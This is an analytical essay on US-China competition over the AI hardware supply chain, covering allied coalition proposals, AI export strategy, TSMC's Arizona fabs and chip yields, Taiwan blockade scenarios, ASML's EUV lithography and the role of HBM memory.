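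Even with every partner added, the American score for raw materials rises only from 0.1 to 0.3, so the whole group depends on China for them. In devices such as phones, drones and robots, the G7+ still scores less than half as high as China. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that one version of Tesla's humanoid robot would cost $131,000 without Chinese parts, instead of $46,000. Rhodium proposes a protected market across the G7+, large enough for allied manufacturers to bring such costs down.

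The index's semiconductor score leaves out chip design and design software, in which American companies lead, so the United States looks barely stronger than China. Averaging also hides chokepoints. Lithography is one of ten kinds of equipment, and equipment is one of five sublayers, so lithography makes up only a fiftieth of the semiconductor score. If the G7+ lost all its lithography machines, its score would fall by only 0.08, yet it could no longer make advanced chips. The totals are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if one important ally left.

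The tie in AI models also depends on what Rhodium Group counted. It combined benchmark performance with downloads of open-weight models, which users can run themselves and which Chinese companies release in large numbers. On performance alone, the United States is ahead. Every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models have trailed by 3 to 14 months. Counting downloads makes sense if wide use matters as much as being first, but frontier-first strategists believe being first matters more.

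The scores help explain why Rhodium Group sees a credible path to self-sufficiency only for China. China already leads in raw materials, energy and devices, and it is working on its main weakness, chips. Since mid-2024 the five largest Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have increased their sales by about 36 percent a year, while the five leading foreign firms' sales in China have fallen slightly. But foreign firms still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for these tools, and TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips is more than 11 times China's capacity for a less advanced generation.

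Even a credible path to self-sufficiency could take China a long time. Rhodium Group is inconsistent about how long. In its pessimistic scenario for 2035, the main text says China has achieved a capability like ASML's EUV lithography, but the appendix says China still lacks it. By then, China could well be largely self-sufficient but with worse chips than everyone else's. That would serve it well in a contest over factories, robots and cheap AI services, but much less well in a race that ends in 2028.

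### Suppliers that improve together

The World Economic Forum article gives a reason to keep the supply chain international even if one country could afford to copy all of it. The suppliers "co-evolve", meaning that progress at one makes progress possible at the others. Better ASML machines allow new chip designs, better manufacturing at TSMC allows new kinds of AI chips, and Samsung then develops the faster memory those chips need. A country that took over every step would have to match each specialist's progress and would lose what the specialists learn from one another. The article argues that by the time the country had reproduced today's machines, the specialists would be several generations ahead.

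A break with suppliers could therefore do the leader more harm than the loss of the chips it had expected to buy. The leader could replace those chips by building factories, but if its technology also improved more slowly from then on, the shortfall would keep growing after the factories opened.

The evidence for this claim comes mostly from China. China has spent about $150 billion, partly to reproduce Dutch lithography, and remains several generations behind. But China also started late and has had to work around export controls, so it is hard to say how much of the delay comes from isolation itself. The United States would start from a better position because it has strong toolmakers and chip designers. The article doesn't estimate how much more slowly a divided supply chain would advance.

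How the losses from a separation are divided also depends on who leaves the coalition or is excluded from it. If the coalition stays together and excludes China, China bears most of the losses. The United States bears more of them if it goes its own way, because the Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies can continue to improve together.

### Becoming the world's default supplier

The market version of the argument starts with customers. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that to keep its advantage, the United States must become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative. The "stack" is everything a country needs to use AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications.

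This argument assumes that the first supplier is hard to replace. According to the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, changing suppliers becomes almost impossible once a health ministry has built its systems on American AI, trained its staff on them and connected its other software to them. The history of batteries also gives some reason to worry about neglecting the market. The United States pioneered lithium-ion batteries, as NYU DRI's *The Architecture of Trust* points out, but by Doshi's figures China now makes three quarters of the world's batteries.

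How easily customers can leave a supplier probably depends on what they buy. Rhodium Group notes that companies can switch between AI models far more easily than they can replace hardware, and that many already use several models at once. An exporter that wants lasting influence would therefore have to sell data centers and chips as well as model access.

The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that companies will do this without help, because they prefer lucrative customers to strategically important ones and poorer countries may lack the money or expertise to buy. The foundation wants the government to organize companies into groups, help them find buyers and finance some projects, focusing on treaty allies and undecided countries in the Global South. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025, already promotes such "full-stack" packages, and companies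 from allied countries can take part.

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a May 2026 essay from American Global Strategies, a firm that advises businesses on geopolitics, calls for the United States to win "the race for global adoption" on quantity and price as well as performance. It goes further than the Foundation for American Innovation by including China among the markets to compete for. It predicts that whoever ends up with the largest AI ecosystem will have a significant presence in China, and says that export controls on general-purpose AI may already no longer be useful.

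Rhodium Group's analysis suggests that selling advanced chips to China would undermine the rest of the export strategy. China cannot yet make enough AI chips for its own needs, so its cloud companies have little to offer abroad. This gives American companies several years to win foreign customers with little Chinese competition. If Chinese companies could buy all the American chips they wanted, they could use them to compete for the same customers.

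### Gradual progress and reliable allies

Both versions assume that AI progresses gradually enough for scale to matter, because companies need years to build factories, bring down costs and win over foreign governments. Rhodium Group sets its scenarios in 2035 and says explicitly in the pessimistic one that no single breakthrough turns the American lead into self-reinforcing dominance. It also lists self-improving AI among the developments that could make its analysis out of date.

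Both versions of the argument also depend on allies staying on America's side. The supply version requires more from them: joint investment, common tariffs and shared rules on which technology to trust. In the market version, they mainly have to keep buying, but they can resent being treated only as customers. French President Emmanuel Macron said at the AI Impact Summit that no country should serve only as a market for foreign companies' models, The Innovator reports. A Brookings article argues for a third technology stack, separate from the American and Chinese ones.

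American policy has made such ideas more attractive. Doshi lists higher tariffs on allies, a threat to seize territory from a NATO member, and tariffs on India higher than those on China. He replies that alliances have survived serious crises before, that the alternatives are worse for everyone, and that allies still need American weapons, technology and buyers. He adds that Vice President JD Vance has called for a trading bloc of allies and partners. These are reasons to think a coalition is possible, but they don't show that one will form soon enough to matter for AI.

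Rhodium Group's pessimistic scenario describes what might happen without a coalition. Governments that trust neither Washington nor Beijing build national AI systems, each too small to be efficient. They quietly accept Chinese money and components to afford these systems. The United States loses customers, and its allies do not gain independence.

### The frontier-first reply

A frontier-first strategist can answer that all of this happens too slowly to matter. Britain's share of manufacturing took 40 years to halve. If AI speeds up research as much as Kokotajlo imagines, a leader could be decades ahead before a larger rival had time to use its factories and home market. The leader could then offer other countries much better technology than China's, and few would refuse it just because they had bought Chinese systems in 2027.

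This is a serious objection to both versions, since neither offers evidence that progress will be gradual. It is strongest against plans that would bring benefits only in the 2030s, such as a protected market for robots or a campaign to win over undecided countries. It is much weaker as an argument that the leader can do without its current suppliers. New chip factories take years to build, so short timelines make keeping those suppliers more important and building a new coalition less important.

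The leader would still need materials and machines to turn better research into economic and military power. The United States alone scores only 0.1 in both raw materials and devices.

### When chips are scarce

The supply and market versions are compatible as long as there are enough chips for everyone, but in a shortage, each chip that goes to a foreign customer is one an American lab cannot use.

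Suppose American AI companies have 100 units of computing power and expect to have 250 a year from now. If the government persuades chipmakers to send 30 percent of the new chips to foreign buyers, the companies end the year with 205. At the growth rate they expected, that puts them about two and a half months behind schedule. If they lead China by 14 months, the delay might be worth accepting for a large share of the world market. If they lead by three months, it would use up most of their lead, even though none of the chips went to China.

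The conflict is smaller if American companies own the data centers abroad. A lab can train a model in Canada as well as in Texas, so the network that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose need not take computing power away from the frontier. It does take power away when allied governments want the chips for their own projects, or when foreign customers' everyday use takes up the data centers' capacity. The Foundation for American Innovation is itself wary of selling chips to national AI projects that are unlikely to succeed. But allies often want those projects most, and refusing to sell chips for them makes the coalition less attractive.

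Scarcity can also help China. As SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have shifted more production to memory for AI chips, ordinary memory has become scarcer and more expensive. According to Rhodium Group, this has raised the revenue of the Chinese memory maker CXMT, whose share of world capacity for the most common type of memory has grown from 10 percent to more than 16 percent since 2024.

Exporting chips would hurt American labs much less if they lacked the electricity to run those chips at home. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is a lack of power to run its chips. If electricity is the tighter limit, sending chips to countries with spare power gives the United States both customers and more usable computing capacity. However, CNAS found in 2026 that chips were the tighter limit, in which case Washington has to choose between supplying its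 labs and supplying its foreign customers.

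## Chip fabrication in Taiwan and Arizona

Most of the scarce chips come from Taiwan, and the United States wants to make more of them at home. By December 2026, TSMC had one working factory near Phoenix, Arizona, which produced about a tenth of the company's advanced output. The factory uses an older process than TSMC's newest factories in Taiwan, and the AI processors it makes still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

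### Why a leading-edge fab is hard to copy

A leading-edge fab, or chip factory, costs around $20 billion, but money is not the main obstacle. The hard part is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. One defect can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. A standard approximation is

Y = e^(−A·D)

where Y is the yield, A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. A phone chip covers about 1 square centimeter and a large AI processor die about 8.

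| Defects per cm² | Yield of a phone chip | Yield of an AI processor die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 74% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

About 60 of these AI dies fit on a wafer. A fab with 0.30 defects per square centimeter gets about 5 working dies per wafer, while a fab with 0.05 gets about 40, using similar machines at similar cost. Designers reduce the loss by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty parts, so actual yields are higher than these estimates. Still, a new chipmaker could run a viable business making phone chips at a defect rate that would be ruinous for AI chips.

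Engineers reduce defects by running many wafers, tracing faults to one of more than a thousand production steps, and adjusting that step. Yields therefore improve with volume, and TSMC has by far the most volume. TSMC also has suppliers nearby. Taiwan's chip industry has more than 300 companies, covering everything from design to testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), a study of the US-Taiwan chip partnership. When a chemical turns out to be slightly impure, the supplier's engineers can be at the fab the same day.

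Customers are also tied to TSMC because they lay out their chips with its process design kit, a set of rules and ready-made circuit blocks that fit its own machines. To move to another foundry, they have to redo much of the layout and test the chip again. Moving between two TSMC fabs that run the same process is far easier. AMD has validated one generation of its server processors in Arizona and plans to make the next one there at 2 nm (AMD 2026).

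TSMC can also bring its experience to fabs abroad. Its first Arizona fab has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. So an advanced process can work well in the United States if the company that developed it moves it there. This is much easier than having an American company match TSMC from scratch, but it leaves the United States dependent on TSMC's engineers and on its willingness to keep sending new technology.

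### The Arizona campus in December 2026

TSMC planned to spend $12 billion on its Arizona project when it chose Phoenix in 2020 and now plans to spend $265 billion. On December 4, 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said that this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei meant the $100 billion it had announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), but the White House stood by the higher figure. TSMC is almost certainly right, since the U.S. Department of Commerce's July press release, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), also gives a total of $265 billion, including the additional $100 billion.

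TSMC plans to have ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center in Arizona, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), but most of these do not exist yet.

| Arizona fab | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026; opening planned by the third quarter of 2027 |
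| Third | 2 nm or better | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm or better | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | 2 nm or better | Groundbreaking in December 2026 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles as fabs and packaging ramp* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates. If the third fab takes as long as the second to get from first equipment to production, it will open around the middle of 2028. TSMC has been speeding up its schedule. Its 2024 plan, as the Greater Phoenix Economic Council described it at the time, did not have the second fab starting production until 2028.

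TSMC may not be able to speed up much more, because machines are scarce. At the December ceremony, Wei told customers that he had no more chips to give them and joked that his equipment suppliers were to blame, according to ETTV America's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠* (2026). Any machine TSMC installs in Phoenix can't go to Taiwan, where the company can usually build faster. Moving production to the United States more quickly could therefore mean fewer chips in total for a few years. It would also cost TSMC money, and investors already worry that overseas fabs will reduce profits, according to Chen's *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (2026).

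### A tenth of the output

Handel Jones, who runs the market research firm International Business Strategies, told the New York Times that TSMC's Arizona fab provides 10 to 12 percent of the company's global supply. According to SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese broadcaster's summary of the Times article, Jones estimates that the fab can process about 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nm, while TSMC's fabs in Taiwan produce 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month. He seems to have divided Arizona's output by Taiwan's. Arizona's share of the combined total is 9 to 11 percent. Jones called the fab a major achievement that helps but doesn't change the situation much.

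He also estimates that Arizona is about two generations behind Taiwan, where TSMC already makes 3 nm and 2 nm chips. The second Arizona fab won't close the gap, because when it opens and starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, TSMC expects to be making 1.6 nm chips in Taiwan.

Taiwanese rules require chip companies to keep their overseas fabs at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. TSMC's production in Arizona is two generations behind, so the rule doesn't currently limit it. One reason for the gap, according to SETN, is that TSMC and its competitors prefer to introduce a new process near the laboratories that developed it. The rule would matter if TSMC wanted to bring its newest process straight to Phoenix, perhaps after the planned research center opens.

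Arizona's two-generation lag is also less of a handicap for AI chips than for phone chips, because Apple usually adopts a new process first and AI chip designers follow later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of TSMC's 4 nm process, and their successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm. Arizona is therefore closer to one generation behind for AI, and when its second fab opens, it should be able to make the kind of processor that AI companies were buying a year earlier.

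### Packaging still happens in Taiwan

An AI company can't use a finished processor die until it is connected to memory. TSMC's CoWoS method first bonds the processor dies and memory stacks to a thin wiring layer, then mounts the assembly on a larger base that connects it to the circuit board. A late mistake can waste two expensive processor dies and all the memory around them, so experience matters almost as much in packaging as in the fab.

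Nvidia promotes its Arizona-made Blackwell dies as proof of a domestic supply chain, but every one of them still goes to Taiwan for packaging (James, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, 2026). The New York Times argued in June 2026 that advanced packaging had made the United States more dependent on Taiwan than before, according to CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026). This is plausible, even after five years of construction in Arizona. Companies in many countries could do ordinary packaging, which was simple work, but AI chips need a much more difficult kind, and TSMC does almost all of it.

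TSMC plans to build its own packaging plants in Arizona and is also working with outside companies. One of them, the American firm Amkor, said in October 2025 that it expected to start production at a new plant near Phoenix in early 2028. Unless another plant opens sooner, the United States will not be able to package TSMC's AI chips at scale before then. Until it can, a new fab adds little security, because its AI processors still have to be sent abroad for packaging.

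### Intel and Samsung

The United States could also turn to two other companies that make advanced chips on its territory, of which only Intel is American. In 2025, Intel began making its own laptop processors at a fab in Chandler, near Phoenix, using a process called 18A, which is roughly in the same class as TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes. It also has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. But it lacks large outside customers, and in July 2025 it warned that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if none signed up. The following month, the US government bought about a tenth of the company. Nvidia then agreed to invest $5 billion and design products jointly with Intel, but it did not promise to have Intel make its AI chips.

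Samsung has built a fab in Taylor, Texas, for its 2 nm process. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip there, which Tesla intends for cars, robots and AI training. Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory, so in principle it could supply a complete AI chip. The Taylor fab would protect the United States against a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, though the engineers and the technology would still come from an ally.

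Both companies need large orders to improve their yields, but customers want to see good yields before they place large orders. The US government could break this deadlock by guaranteeing purchases or paying to redesign important chips. That would be expensive, since the first products would probably be worse than TSMC's, and a company competing at the frontier has little reason to choose them voluntarily. As long as TSMC keeps delivering, each AI company does best by staying with it, even if all of them would be safer with a second supplier.

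### The 2026 trade agreement

Washington has mostly tried to bring TSMC to the United States instead, first with subsidies and then with the threat of tariffs. TSMC received $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona plants. The Trump administration relies more on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president put tariffs on imports on national security grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened 100 percent tariffs on chipmakers that would not build in the United States.

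Under the January 2026 agreement between the United States and Taiwan, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit to support them, according to the Stimson Center. In return, companies that build in the United States can avoid some of the Section 232 tariffs. While a company is building, it may import up to two and a half times the planned capacity of its American fab without paying them. After it finishes, the limit falls to one and a half times, which gives it a reason to start another fab. A company that builds a fab for 30,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 75,000 a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards.

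The U.S. Department of Commerce attributes TSMC's July pledge to the agreement, while TSMC attributes the expansion to strong demand from American customers. Both probably played a part. TSMC probably wouldn't build ten fabs in Arizona just to avoid a tariff, but without the tariff threat it might well have put more of them in Taiwan.

The American and Taiwanese governments disagree about how much chip production should move to the United States. The Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwanese officials called a 40 percent shift of capacity "impossible". Part of the disagreement may arise because the American figure is a share of American demand, while the Taiwanese officials were referring to a share of Taiwan's capacity.

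Even the easier target, 40 percent of North American customers' demand, looks out of reach for TSMC alone. Those customers bring in about three quarters of TSMC's revenue, so the target would be about 30 percent of its output. If TSMC's second and third Arizona fabs each match the first and are running at full capacity by the end of 2028, Arizona would produce 90,000 wafers a month. Its share would be 23 to 26 percent if Taiwan's output stayed the same, but TSMC is expanding in Taiwan too. In July 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, counted 16 fabs and packaging plants that TSMC was building or planning on the island, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Responding to Trump's prediction that the American share of the chip market would reach 50 percent, Kung said the United States could never build that many.

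Two weeks later TSMC raised its Arizona plan to 12 facilities. The gap between that and Kung's 16 for Taiwan is larger than it looks, because the Arizona number includes the fab that is already running, while Kung left out Taiwan's existing ones. Taiwan's fabs are also larger. In 2025 Wei said a six-facility cluster in Arizona would hold about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and better, according to the encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona*. That share may be a more realistic guide to the long run, though the larger plan could raise it in the 2030s if TSMC doesn't expand as quickly in Taiwan.

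### If China blockaded Taiwan

China could cut off the supply of chips without destroying any fabs. Chips are small and valuable enough to leave Taiwan by air, so a blockade would have to stop planes as well as ships to halt exports. But the fabs need electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas. A long blockade could force TSMC to cut production even if some planes got through.

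Losing access to TSMC's plants in Taiwan in December 2026 would stop nearly all of the company's new AI chips. Arizona would keep producing wafers, but it would have nowhere to send the AI processors for packaging. The 9 to 11 percent of TSMC's output that comes from Arizona would therefore help Apple much more than an AI lab.

The situation improves a great deal once the United States can package chips at home. If customers kept their present shares of the Arizona fab, AI companies would get about a tenth of their usual supply. But the government could give AI chips priority, for example under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense-related orders first. AI chips need few wafers. If 60 Blackwell dies fit on a wafer, 60 percent are usable and each chip needs two, then one wafer yields 18 chips, and 30,000 wafers a month yield about 6.5 million chips a year. A Blackwell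 chip has a little more than twice the computing power of an H100, so this would add the equivalent of about 15 million H100s a year, roughly the world's total AI computing power at the start of 2026.

This is a rough upper estimate. It assumes that the packaging industry could handle half a million chips a month and that South Korea would supply enough memory. Using the whole fab for AI chips would also displace its current customers, including Apple, whose chips from Phoenix were due to pass 100 million by the end of 2026, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026). At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, the world would otherwise add about 56 million H100 equivalents in 2027. Even with the whole Arizona fab, AI companies would get only about a quarter of that. This would be a severe cut, though far better than nothing, and the supply would depend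 more on packaging than on the number of new fabs.

A blockade of Taiwan would probably leave the American lead over China in AI hardware mostly unchanged for the first year or two. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72 of every 100 units of the world's AI compute and China has 10. In a normal year, the world would add about 150 more. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, which would be at most 3 units. After a year of blockade, China would therefore have about 13 units and the United States would still have 72. China's total would be somewhat higher because Huawei isn't its only chip designer, and a long blockade would give Chinese factories time to expand.

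This is somewhat reassuring for a frontier-first strategist. But a blockade would still be very damaging if the leader needed several more years of compute growth to reach transformative AI, because its plans would stop while its rival kept working on better algorithms.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that its chip factories protect it, an idea known as the "silicon shield". On this view, the United States would defend the island because it needs the chips, and China would hesitate to attack because it needs them too. If that is right, every factory that moves to Arizona makes Taiwan less safe while making the United States safer.

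The American push to move chip production to the United States has already reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the country, according to the Stimson Center. But the center expects the partnership to strengthen the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry, because AI makes Taiwan's chips more valuable and large investments tie the two countries' companies together. This seems right in the near term. Even under generous assumptions about American production, Taiwan will still make about three quarters of TSMC's advanced wafers when Trump leaves office, so the United States will have nearly as much reason to care about Taiwan as it has today.

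It is less clear that needing the chips makes the United States more willing to fight. American support for Taiwan is older than the chip industry there. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to help Taiwan defend itself, in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. If a war would cut off nearly all new AI chips, a president might also try harder to avoid one and offer Beijing concessions at Taiwan's expense. With some production at home, the president could take a firmer line.

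The Chinese side of the shield has also weakened because American export controls keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, which leaves China with less to lose if the fabs stop. China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, and a blockade would badly damage its trade. But if Chinese leaders believed that the United States was a year or two away from a decisive advantage, they might see the factories as a reason to act, because a blockade would be the most direct way to stop the American buildout without attacking the United States.

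Moving some production to Arizona weakens China's motive to blockade Taiwan, because a blockade would achieve less, but it also weakens America's motive to defend the island. If Arizona makes 10 or even 30 percent of TSMC's output, the trade-off seems good for both Washington and Taipei, since the United States would still need Taiwan badly but could no longer lose its whole supply of TSMC chips at once. At 60 or 70 percent, Taiwan would have much more to fear.

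Taiwan's one-generation rule is meant to preserve the protection the island gets from foreign dependence on its chips, however many fabs are built abroad. The rule works best for products that need the newest process immediately, such as phones. AI chips usually use an older process, so Arizona could eventually make all the processors American AI companies need without breaking the rule.

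## Lithography machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea

Even if fabs in Arizona one day made every processor that American AI companies need, they would still depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the processors would still need memory that comes mostly from South Korea. A fab can use a lithography machine for decades, but every AI chip needs new memory. Losing access to ASML would therefore hurt chip production gradually, while losing Korean memory would stop production of most new AI chips within months.

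### How an EUV machine works

The Rayleigh criterion gives the size of the smallest feature a lithography machine can print:

CD = k₁ · λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is that smallest size. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus it. The factor k₁ accounts for the rest of the process, and good chipmakers get it down to about 0.3.

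| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature if k₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion, the older type | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV, the newest type | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

A machine that prints 12 nm lines can make "3 nm" chips because the names of chip generations no longer match the size of anything on the chip. Chipmakers can print finer lines with the older machines by splitting one pattern into several exposures, as Chinese companies do. But each additional exposure takes time and can be slightly misaligned.

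Making the light is the hard part. An EUV machine fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber, and a powerful laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light, which a curved mirror collects.

Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Air absorbs it too, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Even the best mirrors, with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, lose about 30 percent of the light at each reflection. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). One of the mirrors is the mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The others shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The wafer moves a little after each exposure until copies of the pattern cover it. ASML's standard model processes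 220 wafers an hour.

### Why ASML has no rival

Much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was American. In the late 1990s, a group of companies led by Intel paid three US national laboratories to develop the technology, and ASML gained access to the results. The other two big lithography companies, Nikon and Canon of Japan, eventually gave up on EUV. Chipmakers did not use ASML's EUV machines in mass production until the late 2010s, even though Intel, Samsung and TSMC had bought shares in ASML in 2012 and helped pay for the research.

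A new competitor would need at least as much patience, and ASML is still investing heavily. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its annual report. The competitor would also have trouble buying parts, because ASML has an exclusive arrangement with Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes its mirrors. And it would have to persuade a chipmaker to risk a $20 billion fab on an unproven machine.

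### The companies behind ASML

ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and it buys many of its most specialized parts from one of them. Zeiss is its only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and Zeiss's output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML warns in its annual report that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for a long period, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". The Dutch monopoly therefore depends on a German company. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that hits the tin droplets.

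Some of the most important parts are American. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, develops and builds the EUV light source around Trumpf's laser. ASML's factory in Wilton, Connecticut, makes parts that hold and move the mask. ASML could not build EUV machines in the Netherlands without these two sites.

ASML's reliance on light sources from Cymer in San Diego gives Washington some influence over the company, which is one reason the Netherlands has gone along with American export controls. But this influence is more useful for keeping machines out of China than for getting them into the United States. If the American government stopped Cymer's shipments, ASML could not finish machines for anyone, including the fabs in Arizona. The United States would also be unable to build the machines with Cymer's light sources alone if the Dutch or German government stopped exports.

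China also has a small part in the supply chain. ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earths, and the company began preparing in early 2024 for Chinese restrictions on them. It reported no material effect on customers in 2025.

### Sold out for 2027

In the first half of 2026, ASML sold 29 standard EUV machines for €6.71 billion and three High-NA machines for €1.19 billion, according to its *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026). That is an average of about €231 million for a standard machine and €396 million for a High-NA one.

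ASML can make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and in July it was considering another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. At the end of 2025 it had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders for all its products, more than that year's sales. By July 2026 it had nearly sold out its EUV capacity for 2027 and had many orders for 2028, according to *ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand*. In October it said that even the planned expansion would not meet demand in 2027 and 2028, as Nordqvist reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). Some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

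American fabs would need only a modest share of this output. A fab the size of TSMC's first one in Arizona that processed 30,000 wafers a month and printed 20 layers of each with EUV would need 600,000 exposures a month. A machine running nonstop at 220 wafers an hour would make about 158,000. If real machines achieve half of that, the fab would need about eight, which would cost roughly €1.8 billion and equal an eighth of ASML's 2026 output.

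So even a rapid American buildout would not need most of the world's EUV machines, but it would need early delivery, and the companies ahead in the queue are mostly building in other countries. South Korea accounted for 39 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, Taiwan for 28 percent and the United States for 11 percent. China accounted for 16 percent, although it can't buy EUV machines. These figures include older types of machines and servicing, so they are only a rough guide to where EUV machines are going, but they suggest that the United States isn't yet catching up.

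### Keeping installed machines running

ASML says about 95 percent of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, still work, and ASML plans to support them until at least 2035. Chipmakers would therefore keep most of their existing capacity if ASML stopped selling new machines.

But they might not keep it for long if ASML also stopped servicing the machines. Even the PAS 5500 needs a special program in which ASML redesigns obsolete electronics and reconstructs knowledge lost when engineers retired. EUV machines need much more maintenance. Tin builds up on the mirror that collects the light, droplet generators wear out, and ASML engineers work at customers' fabs to replace such parts and keep the machines aligned. The 95 percent figure is weak evidence of how long EUV machines can last, because almost none of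 them are more than ten years old.

Services and upgrades brought in €5.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or 29 percent of ASML's sales, and almost €3.3 billion more in the third quarter. Upgrades are the fastest way to increase chip production because a chipmaker can get more wafers from a machine it already owns without waiting for a new one. A break with ASML would end these upgrades immediately, even if the chipmaker had plenty of spare parts.

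Some of the engineers who do this work are in the United States. ASML opened a training academy in Phoenix in 2025, and it has offices near most American fabs. If relations with the Netherlands broke down, these engineers could keep machines running for a while, but they could not make a new Zeiss mirror.

Past deliveries matter more in lithography than in AI chips. Going by its yearly sales, ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. If it sells about 65 more in 2026, fewer than a fifth of the total will be less than a year old at the end of that year, compared with about 60 percent of AI computing power. A chipmaker that lost access to new EUV machines would therefore fall behind its plans much more slowly than an AI company that lost access to new chips. However, most of the 300 machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so they protect TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix more than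 they protect the United States.

### American attempts at other light sources

A few American projects aim to replace parts of this system. xLight, a California startup whose executive chairman is the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets. One accelerator could supply several machines with more light than they get today. In December 2025, the US Department of Commerce agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in the company, which had not yet shown a working light source attached to a lithography machine. xLight hoped to process its first wafers by 2028.

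xLight designed its light source to work with ASML's machines. If it succeeds, it will replace Trumpf's laser and some of Cymer's work, and make each machine more productive. The fab will still need ASML and Zeiss for the rest.

Substrate, a San Francisco startup, wants to replace the whole lithography machine with one that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, and then to run its own American foundry. In October 2025, it published images of printed features about 12 nm wide, roughly what a High-NA machine prints in practice. That is an achievement, but printing small features is the easiest part of lithography to demonstrate. A production machine must also align dozens of layers to within a couple of nanometers, process hundreds of wafers an hour and run for months with few defects. When Substrate released the images, it had published no evidence that its machine could do any of this.

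A third project, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is testing a new kind of laser to fire at tin droplets. The laboratory thinks the laser could make EUV sources about ten times as efficient as today's. This would improve the present design, much as xLight's project would.

ASML's history suggests how long the remaining steps could take. ASML built its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV more than ten years later. AI may speed up this kind of engineering, and a startup can learn from ASML's work. Still, it would be optimistic to count on an American alternative before the 2030s.

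### Why an AI chip stalls without HBM

A processor can only calculate with numbers that have reached it from memory. Moving those numbers is often the slowest step in running a large language model, because the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, to produce each word or part of a word.

An Nvidia H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters has to read all of them from its HBM to generate each token. The HBM delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so this takes about 21 milliseconds. The calculation requires roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which the H100 can finish in 0.07 milliseconds at about 2,000 trillion operations a second. With only one user, the processor would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

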